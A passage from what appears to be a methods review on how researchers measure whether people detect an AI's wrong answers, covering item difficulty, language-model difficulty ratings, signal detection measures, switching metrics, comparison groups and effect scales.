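|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 3 | 93% | 4% |
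| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8 | 57% | 26% |
| Above 0.5 | 3 | 34% | 51% |

Items that drew more disagreement also drew more errors here, so the score picked out items that people found hard. But on the three hardest biographies, participants working alone chose the AI's wrong answer more often than the right one, which the 12 volunteers had not done. Much of the agreement with the AI on those items may therefore reflect what people would have answered anyway.

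Disagreement can also come from a bad answer key. One of the three hardest biographies describes a woman with a degree in psychology who served as a professor at Harvard for ten years. The dataset lists her as a psychologist, so the AI's answer of "professor" counts as an error, but a participant who accepted it made a reasonable choice. Reading the most disputed items is a good way to find faults in the key, and a set of 14 is small enough for readers to do it too. Careless participants can also cause disagreement. Zhang and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or spent less than five seconds per item on average.

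### Asking participants how hard it was

Zhang and colleagues originally planned to have participants rate the difficulty of each decision just after making it. They dropped this plan after testing it, partly because the ratings could drift over the session. A participant might rate the first three items 1 out of 5, the lowest difficulty, then meet easier ones and realise that the earlier items deserved a 2. Rating every decision also distracted people from the decisions themselves.

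Self-ratings measure how hard a task feels, which is what matters for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Parkes, who found that people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, rather than when it was objectively complex. People decide whether to rely on an AI partly by judging how well they would do without it, and they can base that judgment only on their own impression of the task.

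The impression can be wrong, though. Baer and colleagues' participants often said they understood the AI when they could barely predict its decisions. Difficulty ratings are especially hard to interpret when people give them after seeing an AI's answer, because a fluent explanation may make a question seem simpler than it is. If so, researchers who sort questions by those ratings will put some hard ones in the easy group because the explanation was persuasive.

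Some of these problems have partial solutions. Researchers can show everyone a very easy and a very hard example at the start, so that the scale means the same thing throughout. They can have a separate group rate the items without seeing the AI's answers. Or they can ask for ratings at the end, with the items on screen again, which avoids the interruptions but relies on people staying to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 91 of the 200 participants completed an optional survey at the end about how much they had considered the AI's predictions.

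Ratings of familiarity have similar weaknesses, because people who know a little about a subject may not realise how much they don't know. A short test, like the one Morrison and colleagues gave their birdwatchers, is usually better because it measures people's knowledge directly.

### Ratings by experts and language models

Experts or the researchers themselves can sort items by difficulty before anyone answers them, which is a quick way to assemble candidate items. Zhang and colleagues began this way, choosing one easy, one medium and one hard biography for each combination of profession and gender. But people who know an answer may misjudge how hard the item is for someone who doesn't. Separate ratings from several experts will show whether they agree, though they can all make the same mistake. The main check is still how well people do on the items unaided.

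Researchers now sometimes use a language model to rate task difficulty. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o score exam questions from 1 to 9 and grouped the scores into low, medium and high difficulty. They mention no comparison with human error rates when describing this step, so it matters how well such scores usually track those rates.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this directly. They gave 21 models about 4,200 questions from four exams, together with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. They then compared the estimates with difficulty values based on real test-takers. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. These are the results for three OpenAI models:

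| Exam | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average of all 21 models. Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with the true difficulties, both follow a bell curve, and a researcher takes the third of the questions that the model rates hardest. About half of them will belong in the hardest third, compared with a third if the researcher had picked at random, and about one in six will belong in the easiest third. The "hard" group would still be clearly harder on average with hundreds of questions, but it might not be with five or ten.

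The ratings also clustered together and were too low, so a question that a model calls "medium" may be hard for people. Agreement among several models is not much reassurance, because Li and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with the human results. Averaging GPT-5's ordinary ratings with those it gave while playing a weak, an average and a strong student raised its average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. These models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may do better, but there is no reason to assume so, because the stronger models in the study were not reliably better judges of difficulty.

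Another approach is to have language models answer the questions and treat their mistakes as a sign of difficulty, but this worked even less well. In Li and colleagues' data, the correlations with human difficulty ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT maths. The main problem is that the models are too capable. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to act like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

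Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between models' error rates on maths problems and human ratings of their difficulty, though this comparison doesn't use human error rates. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes simulated test-takers that reproduce much of the human order of question difficulty on some tests and little of it on others, and often get the level of difficulty wrong. It cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national exam in Brazil.

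How hard an AI's output is to judge matters more for research on detection, but there is less evidence about it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares how people and language models rated 1,600 summaries. The two groups agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly agreed about which were difficult to judge, with a correlation of 0.04 for the larger models. These results may not carry over from summaries to exam questions or explanations, but a researcher who wants to know which explanations people will find hard to check should probably not ask a model.

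### What else changes when items get harder

Even when the hard items are harder, they may differ from the easy ones in other ways, such as being longer or covering less familiar subjects. In Fan and colleagues' study, trust in wrong answers also varied strongly with the subject of the question. Each participant saw a balanced mix of subjects and of difficulty levels, but the hard questions may still have covered different subjects from the easy ones. If more of the hard questions were about medicine and more of the easy ones about mathematics, a difference between the subjects could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

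Comparing results from different experiments is even riskier. In the 2023 review, over 93% of the tasks with low component complexity had low stakes and required no special knowledge, while highly complex tasks tended to involve high stakes and expertise. If doctors using a diagnostic system behave differently from volunteers rating films, task complexity is only one of many possible reasons.

The quality of the explanation is probably the hardest thing to hold constant. A convincing argument for a wrong answer is difficult to write when the question is easy, because it has to contradict something most people know. On a hard question, the same model can produce an argument that sounds reasonable. People might then catch more errors on easy items because the explanations are worse. One solution is for independent judges to rate the explanations, as radiologists did for Kayser and colleagues,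 and then to compare easy and hard items whose explanations got similar ratings. The judges have to know the subject well, or the difficulty of the question will affect their ratings too.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making an easy and a hard version of the same item. For example, they can keep the wording of an arithmetic problem but use larger numbers. This works well for effort difficulty but is harder to do for decision difficulty, although they could remove a revealing sentence from a biography.

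The number of items also limits what a study can show. Zhang and colleagues had 200 participants, but only three of the biographies that the AI got wrong counted as hard. With 2,000 participants, they would have a very precise estimate for those three biographies, but we would learn little more about hard biographies in general. The trip-planning experiment had just four scenarios in each of its six conditions. With so few scenarios, one unusual one can create an apparent effect of difficulty or hide a real one.

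Finally, the results apply only to the range of difficulty tested and to people like the participants. Zhang and colleagues' biographies have difficulty scores from 0.055 to 0.611, on a scale where 1 means that people can only guess. The data don't cover scores between 0.611 and 1, where many real questions may lie. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Tasks that are hard for novices may be routine for specialists, and the studies included very few questions that specialists find hard.

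### What to look for in a published study

Most of the information a reader needs should be in the methods section or an appendix:

- The study should print at least one item from each level. Trying a few is the quickest way to tell whether they are hard because of the work, the choice between answers or the knowledge they require.
- It should report how people did on each level without the AI, ideally using participants from the main study. The share who chose the AI's wrong answer unprompted is as useful as the share who were right.
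- If experts or a language model set the levels, look for a comparison with human answers to the same items. A correlation from some other exam is a poor substitute.
- Count the items at each level on which the AI was wrong. This number is often much smaller than the total number of items, and a large number of participants does not make up for it.
- Check whether easy and hard items have similar subjects and lengths, and whether anyone rated the explanations separately from the answers.
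- If almost everyone is right at the easiest level, or almost everyone is guessing at the hardest, there is little room for an explanation to change the result in that direction, and finding no effect there means little.

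## Measuring detection separately from trust

Suppose a participant reads Theta's wrong answer about the population of Brazil. Researchers could ask how much the participant trusts Theta, record whether they submit Theta's answer, or see whether they abandon their own earlier answer. Researchers could also ask whether Theta is right, or what is wrong with its reasoning. The results can differ, because a participant might give Theta a low trust rating and still submit its wrong answer, or reject the answer without noticing the error in the explanation.

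### Trust ratings

A trust rating usually describes the whole system. Someone who gives an AI 2 out of 7 after twenty questions may have caught several errors, or they may dislike AI in general, or they may have found the questions hard and felt unsure about everything. If they would have given the same rating to a system that made no mistakes, the rating is not evidence that they noticed any errors.

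Researchers can measure detection more closely if they collect a trust rating for every answer and compare the ratings for right and wrong ones, much as Fan and colleagues measured the gap in trust between honest and manipulated explanations. A participant who rates every answer 2 shows low trust but no gap. Even a clear gap doesn't show whether people would reject a wrong answer, because someone whose trust falls from 6 to 5 when the AI is wrong may still accept what it says.

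Ratings predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. This moderate correlation leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Because it covers advice of any quality, it also doesn't show that people who gave low ratings were better at spotting bad advice.

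Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found that the group reporting more trust in an AI switched to its answers less. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the AI's predictions, half of which were wrong. One group also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people in that group switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. Yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Both differences could easily be chance, given the small groups, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

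### Agreement, switching, verdicts and named flaws

Agreement with wrong answers is the most common measure of over-reliance. It records behaviour, but a person who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that needless corrections count against the person. Many experiments do not examine over-reliance and under-reliance equally. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance.

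A single score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice can rise even if people can't tell which advice is right. When an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

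Switching shows that the AI's advice changed a participant's answer, while agreement alone does not. But a measure of switching leaves out participants who already believed Theta's false claim, even if the explanation made them more certain. And a participant who keeps a correct answer may have noticed the AI's mistake or ignored the AI.

Researchers can also ask people directly whether the AI's output is correct. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants confirmed or rejected information that an AI had extracted. These verdicts are easier to interpret than agreement because they are explicitly about the AI. However, asking for a verdict alerts people that the AI may be wrong, so they may check more carefully than they would at work or at home. As with any rejection, a person may also correctly reject the output because they already knew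 the answer.

The strongest evidence that someone noticed a flaw is that they named it. In the Eurovision experiment, Spillner and colleagues told participants that the AI had learned only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Some explanations still included praise for the singer's "emotive delivery" or the song's upbeat tempo, neither of which the AI could have learned from that data. None of the 23 people who answered questions about the explanations pointed this out, although one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other.

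Failing to name a flaw is weaker evidence than naming one. People may sense that an argument is wrong but be unable to say why, just as about half of Baer and colleagues' best performers used a pattern in the curves that they couldn't name. They may also have forgotten the details by the end of the session. If researchers ask "What is wrong with this explanation?" after every item, some people will invent faults in sound explanations. Researchers therefore have to ask the question about right answers too, and someone who doesn't know which explanations were flawed should score the replies.

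### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

Agreement and verdicts both yield two numbers: H, the share of right AI answers that people accept, and F, the share of wrong ones they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, turns these into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of acceptance bias, c:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

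The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The idea behind the formulas is that every AI answer leaves the person with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers seem more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The person accepts any answer that seems convincing enough, and c describes how convincing it has to be. A negative c means they tend to accept answers, and a positive c means they tend to reject them.

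Here is an invented example with easy and hard items:

| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Hard items | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | −0.61 |

For the easy items, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −(1.28 − 0.84)/2 = −0.22. For the hard items, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.65) is 0.39, so d′ is 0.46 and c is −0.61 (calculated from unrounded z-values). On the hard items, people are much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more inclined to accept any answer the AI gives.

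Either change alone would have led people to accept more wrong answers. If only the bias had changed, people would have accepted 33% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. If only the sensitivity had changed, they would have accepted 50% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. A study that reported only the rise from 20% to 65% could not distinguish a change in bias from a change in sensitivity, and the two probably call for different remedies. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might make people less ready to accept its answers, but it won't help them work out which answers are wrong.

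For Kim and colleagues' group averages, the formulas give a d′ of −0.33 for Theta's bare answers and −0.17 for its answers with explanations. Both values are negative because participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Acceptance bias went from −0.61 without explanations to −0.86 with them. So the explanations mainly made participants more accepting, and at most slightly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

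Being ready to accept an AI's answers can be reasonable. The best threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for it. If an AI is wrong a tenth of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person should reject an answer only if their impression of it is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as serious as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls to one. Low sensitivity can't be justified this way, because at the same threshold, a person who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

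Both measures are awkward to calculate when there are few items. In a study like Kim and colleagues', with four right and four wrong answers, a participant might accept all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, so the shares become 4.5/5 and 0.5/5, and d′ becomes 2.56, the highest score possible in such a study.

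Pooling everyone's responses avoids the infinite values but introduces a different error. If two people each have a d′ of 2, but one has a bias of −1 and the other a bias of 1, their pooled acceptance rates give a d′ of only 1.28. Pooling makes the difference in bias between them look like lower sensitivity. If people differ more in their readiness to accept explanations on hard items than on easy ones, pooling could create or exaggerate a drop in sensitivity.

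Researchers also differ in what they count as a hit. Some count catching an error rather than accepting a right answer, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A positive c then means that people tend to accept answers.

### False trust

Users may care more about a different number, the share of the answers they accepted that are wrong. This is false trust. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases,

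$$\text{false trust} = \frac{eF}{eF + (1-e)H}.$$

For the hard items in the invented example, false trust is 0.325/(0.325 + 0.40), or about 45%, when the AI is wrong half the time. If the AI is wrong a tenth of the time and people behave the same way, false trust drops to 0.065/(0.065 + 0.72), or about 8%.

| How often the AI is wrong | Easy items | Hard items | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
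| Half the time | 18% | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth of the time | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The last column shows that, on the hard items, people do only slightly better than someone who accepts every answer, at both error rates. The 8% figure looks reassuring almost entirely because of the AI's accuracy.

False trust figures, such as those for reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' study, mean little without the AI's error rate. Experimenters often make the AI wrong half the time to get enough wrong answers to study, and false trust will usually be lower with a more accurate product. It may fall less than the formula predicts, because people who rarely see an error may check less and accept a larger share of the wrong answers.

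Real systems tend to make more mistakes on harder questions, so false trust can rise with difficulty even if people's ability to spot errors stays the same. In the table, when acceptance rates stay at their easy-item values, false trust rises from 2% to 18% just because the AI errs more often. To test whether people got worse at detection, experimenters should keep the error rate the same at every level of difficulty, or report H and F.

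### Comparing first and final answers

H and F include cases where the AI merely repeated what the person already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that leave these cases out. The participant answers, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right:

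$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the final answer is right}}{\text{all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right}}.$$

Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the final answer is right}}{\text{all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong}}.$$

Schemmer and colleagues measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct AI advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew when to switch would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see a moral difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a right answer and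 an AI that fails to correct a wrong one.

They tested the measures on 200 people and later excluded one. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 30% | 39% |
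| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 72% | 69% |
| Switched to wrong advice (100% minus RSR) | 28% | 31% |
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights made people more willing to take correct advice (p = 0.05) but barely changed their trust ratings, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

People given only the advice switched 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. They mostly kept their own answers, whatever the AI advised. This suggests that they could barely recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that they could. With highlights, d′ rises to about 0.23, which is still very low. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. However,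 RSR did fall slightly, and with a standard error of about 3 points in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of several points.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in a reanalysis of ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI at first, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to take either. In the four datasets that tested explanations, there was no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

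That positive bias is consistent with the negative one among Theta's users, because Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, while Kim and colleagues' agreement rates include everyone who already agreed with Theta. Values of c and d′ are therefore not comparable between the two kinds of study.

RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the participant's initial answer matches the AI's, so they can miss errors that people detect. If both start with the same wrong answer, and the participant then notices a flaw in the explanation and corrects the answer, neither metric counts it. Yet this may be the clearest case of someone detecting an error through an explanation. Opportunities for this kind of detection should be more common on hard items, because more people start out wrong.

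RSR is also calculated from fewer and less typical people as tasks get harder. Morrison and colleagues' non-experts could name very few birds unaided, so their RSR would be based on a few lucky guesses and a few species that someone happened to know. If the people who still start with the right answer on hard items are mostly those who know the subject well, RSR could stay high while almost everyone else accepts the AI's mistakes.

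### An experiment that measured switching

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used first and final answers to study how closely people attend to explanations. Participants saw data about 15 Portuguese university students, including grades, family background and tuition debt, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw no explanation, and the rest saw highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text showing which data had influenced the AI.

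Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% of the time at the end. This is a real improvement, but copying every suggestion would have scored 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 42.9% of the time, and they did so more often when it was right. The text explanations had very different effects depending on whether people said they had experience with AI:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
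|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| Text explanation, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the group averages. People without AI experience switched to right suggestions far more often when they read a text. This would look like a success if the AI had always been right, but they followed wrong suggestions almost as often. People with experience were more cautious and seemed somewhat better able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. However, the subgroups are small, the analysis was exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues described this breakdown without testing it.

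The researchers also tested whether people read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. This was the easiest student in the set, and they had all already answered correctly and seen the AI agree, so they were not necessarily careless about the task. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it did not, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

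People probably catch more wrong answers on easy tasks, because they know the right ones. But when an easy question has a right answer and a bad explanation, they may have little reason to read the explanation. The usual expectation that people detect more on easy tasks may therefore not hold for errors in explanations. Measures based on accepting or rejecting the answer would not show whether people noticed these errors.

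### Whether a first answer changes the result

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they respond to it. They may defend the answer they committed to, or they may have thought enough about the problem to see where the AI went wrong. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 collected answers in two or more steps, so any such effect would affect most of the research on appropriate reliance.

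Spillner and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons that suggest answering before seeing the AI's recommendation has an effect. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI than people who saw its recommendation immediately. Green and Chen found that answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Less agreement could mean better detection, more stubbornness or both, and distinguishing between them requires measuring agreement separately for right and wrong advice.

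The evidence for stubbornness is mixed. In the Eurovision experiment, people switched in only 8% of disagreements, and Spillner and colleagues suggested that they had become attached to their first choice. In the 2025 experiment, people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch. That fits with attachment, because they don't seem to have had better grounds for confidence. First answers that took over 20 seconds were no more accurate than those that took under two. But Eurovision participants who took longer at first switched more often, which the researchers attributed to uncertainty.

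Asking people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's may well affect detection more on hard questions than on easy ones. Most people form an answer to an easy question as soon as they read it, so writing it down changes little. On a hard question, many users would go straight to the AI's answer. If an experimenter makes them attempt the problem first, they might notice an error in the AI's answer that they would otherwise have missed. If so, the experiment will underestimate how much difficulty reduces detection in ordinary use.

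Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating switches from a separate group that never sees the AI. Suppose 40% of that group disagree with the AI's answer, compared with 30% of the people who see it. The 10-point difference suggests that a quarter of those who would have disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Berger and colleagues used this method for the datasets that had no first answers. It measures only net movement, so switches towards and away from the AI's answer cancel out. It is also unreliable for questions with few respondents, where chance differences between the groups can look like switching. Berger and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which rules out impossible negative rates but tends to raise the average.

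Researchers can check this more directly by randomly assigning some participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice and others to see it immediately, with the same easy and hard items for both groups. Both groups can give a final answer, so H and F can be calculated for each. If answering first changes d′ or c more on the hard items than on the easy ones, the way the researchers measured detection contributes to the difficulty effect they found.

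## Comparison groups and the analysis of difficulty

People who accept an AI's wrong answer to a hard question may have been persuaded by the explanation or by the answer alone, or they may have chosen the same answer without the AI. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need one group to work alone, one to see only the AI's answer, and one to see the answer with its explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the answer, and comparing the last two measures what the explanation adds. To find out whether difficulty changes either effect, researchers need to test all three groups on both easy and hard questions.

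### What the unaided and answer-only groups add

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people whether tutors had praised students effectively. Each person judged 20 responses without AI help, 20 with a verdict from GPT-4, 20 with the verdict and written reasons for it, and two further sets with highlights. The verdict was wrong four times in each set with AI help. Because only two judgements were possible, anyone who was wrong on those items had given the same judgement as the AI.

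| Wrong judgements where the AI was wrong | Trained tutors | Paid online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The bottom row alone doesn't show how many tutors the AI misled. Three quarters of the tutors in that row were wrong, but about half would have been wrong without the AI. The AI's verdict added 14 percentage points and its reasons another 9.

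The baseline was high because the AI's mistakes fell on items that people also found hard. Working alone, both groups judged about 70% of all items correctly, but fewer than half of the ones the AI got wrong. This overlap is probably common. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports that questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for two language models, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.58. On easy items, few people choose the AI's wrong answer unprompted, so leaving out the unaided group barely changes the estimate of over-reliance. On hard items, such as the three hardest biographies, most of the apparent over-reliance can be errors that people would have made without the AI. If a question has more than two options, researchers need to know how many unaided people chose the AI's wrong answer, not just how many were right, because people who were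 wrong may have chosen a different option.

Taking all three measurements from the same person requires fewer participants. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual pattern puzzles, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while confidence rose only at the last step. The explanation seems to have raised confidence but not accuracy. However, participants had already answered twice before they read it, and some may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

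Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with separate groups on LSAT questions. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its answer and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation from ChatGPT-5. This is a large improvement, but each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers. No group worked unaided, so it is unclear whether people with the explanation did better or worse on those questions than they would have alone.

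### Percentage points and odds ratios

In this invented example, people work either alone or with an AI that gives a wrong answer and an explanation. The figures are the share of people in each group who choose the AI's wrong answer.

| | Alone | With AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.4 |
| Hard items | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.5 |

Compared with the unaided group, people who see the AI's explanations have an error rate 10 percentage points higher on both hard and easy items. If the study had no unaided group, the AI would seem to mislead people far more on hard items, because the error rate with AI is 50% on those and 15% on easy ones.

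If the effect is measured by the odds ratio instead, the AI has a bigger effect on easy items. The odds of choosing the wrong answer are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who don't. On easy items, the odds rise from 5/95 to 15/85, a factor of about 3.4. On hard items, they rise from 40/60 to 50/50, a factor of 1.5.

A third calculation reverses the order again. Among people who would not have chosen the wrong answer on their own, the AI persuaded a net 10 of 95 (11%) on easy items and a net 10 of 60 (17%) on hard ones.

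A statistical interaction is present when the size of one effect depends on something else, such as when an explanation misleads people more on hard items than on easy ones. In the example, the scale determines whether there is an interaction and in which direction. This would also be true if the 5% and 40% came from people who saw only the answer and the 15% and 50% from people who also saw the explanation. Using the same data and making no mistakes, one researcher could compare odds and report that explanations are more misleading on easy questions, while another could compare percentage points and report that difficulty makes no difference. Researchers often use odds by default, because logistic regression, the usual model for yes/no outcomes, works with them.

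In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) recommend choosing the scale to suit the decision. A hospital that wants to know how many extra wrong diagnoses an AI will cause should use percentage points. A psychologist who wants to know how strongly an explanation influences people may prefer odds, but then has to assume that a particular curve relates that influence to people's answers. The sensitivity measure d′ depends on a similar assumption.

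Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that changing the scale cannot remove an interaction that crosses over. If an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 20% to 15% on easy items and raised it from 40% to 50% on hard ones, no rescaling that keeps the percentages in order could make the two effects equal. When both effects go in the same direction, as in the table, some rescaling may remove the interaction.

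Trust ratings have the same problem. If people give an AI 6.5 out of 7 on easy items, an explanation can raise that rating by at most half a point, so its effect will look larger on hard items. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that conventional regression models often produce false interactions when their assumptions don't fit the outcome's scale. A study should therefore report the raw percentage or average for every group at every difficulty level, so that readers can try other scales.

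### How often the AI is wrong

Whether AI advice seems to help can depend on how often the AI is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data on reviews and LSAT questions. On beer reviews, people with AI advice scored 11.3 points higher than people working alone when the AI was right and 13.2 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right 84% of the time, so the advice raised overall accuracy by about 7 points. If the AI had been right half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the advice would have lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

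People may react differently, though, if they notice more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten diagrams that an AI had tried to draw, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the AI succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not detectably depend on whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams. If people see an AI make more mistakes in the hard part of an experiment, they may therefore become warier there because of the number of mistakes rather than the difficulty of the questions.

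Telling participants how accurate the AI is gives them all a similar starting point. In their three-step experiment, Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI was 76% accurate. But a single figure may mislead participants if the AI is much less accurate on the hard items. The order of the errors matters too. Chen and colleagues made the AI right on the first five items of every set so that participants would not lose confidence in it, which may have increased over-reliance later.

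### Feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model. The model consistently argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model much more, accepting its position 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they accepted the helpful model's position 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's 48%, and the researchers concluded that the model's record had made no difference.

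Experimenters who tell participants whether the AI was right are partly measuring how well people learn that it is unreliable. A participant who has just learned that the AI's last four answers were wrong can reject the fifth without reading the explanation. Withholding feedback reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, because people who know the answer to an easy question can see that the AI is wrong. They may then distrust it on the hard questions that follow.

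### Payment and time limits

Checking an answer takes effort, and participants may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the decision with a simple model. A person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and pays an effort cost λ for working it out. If they are right with probability P_H alone and the AI is right with probability P_AI, accepting the AI's answer pays when

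$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

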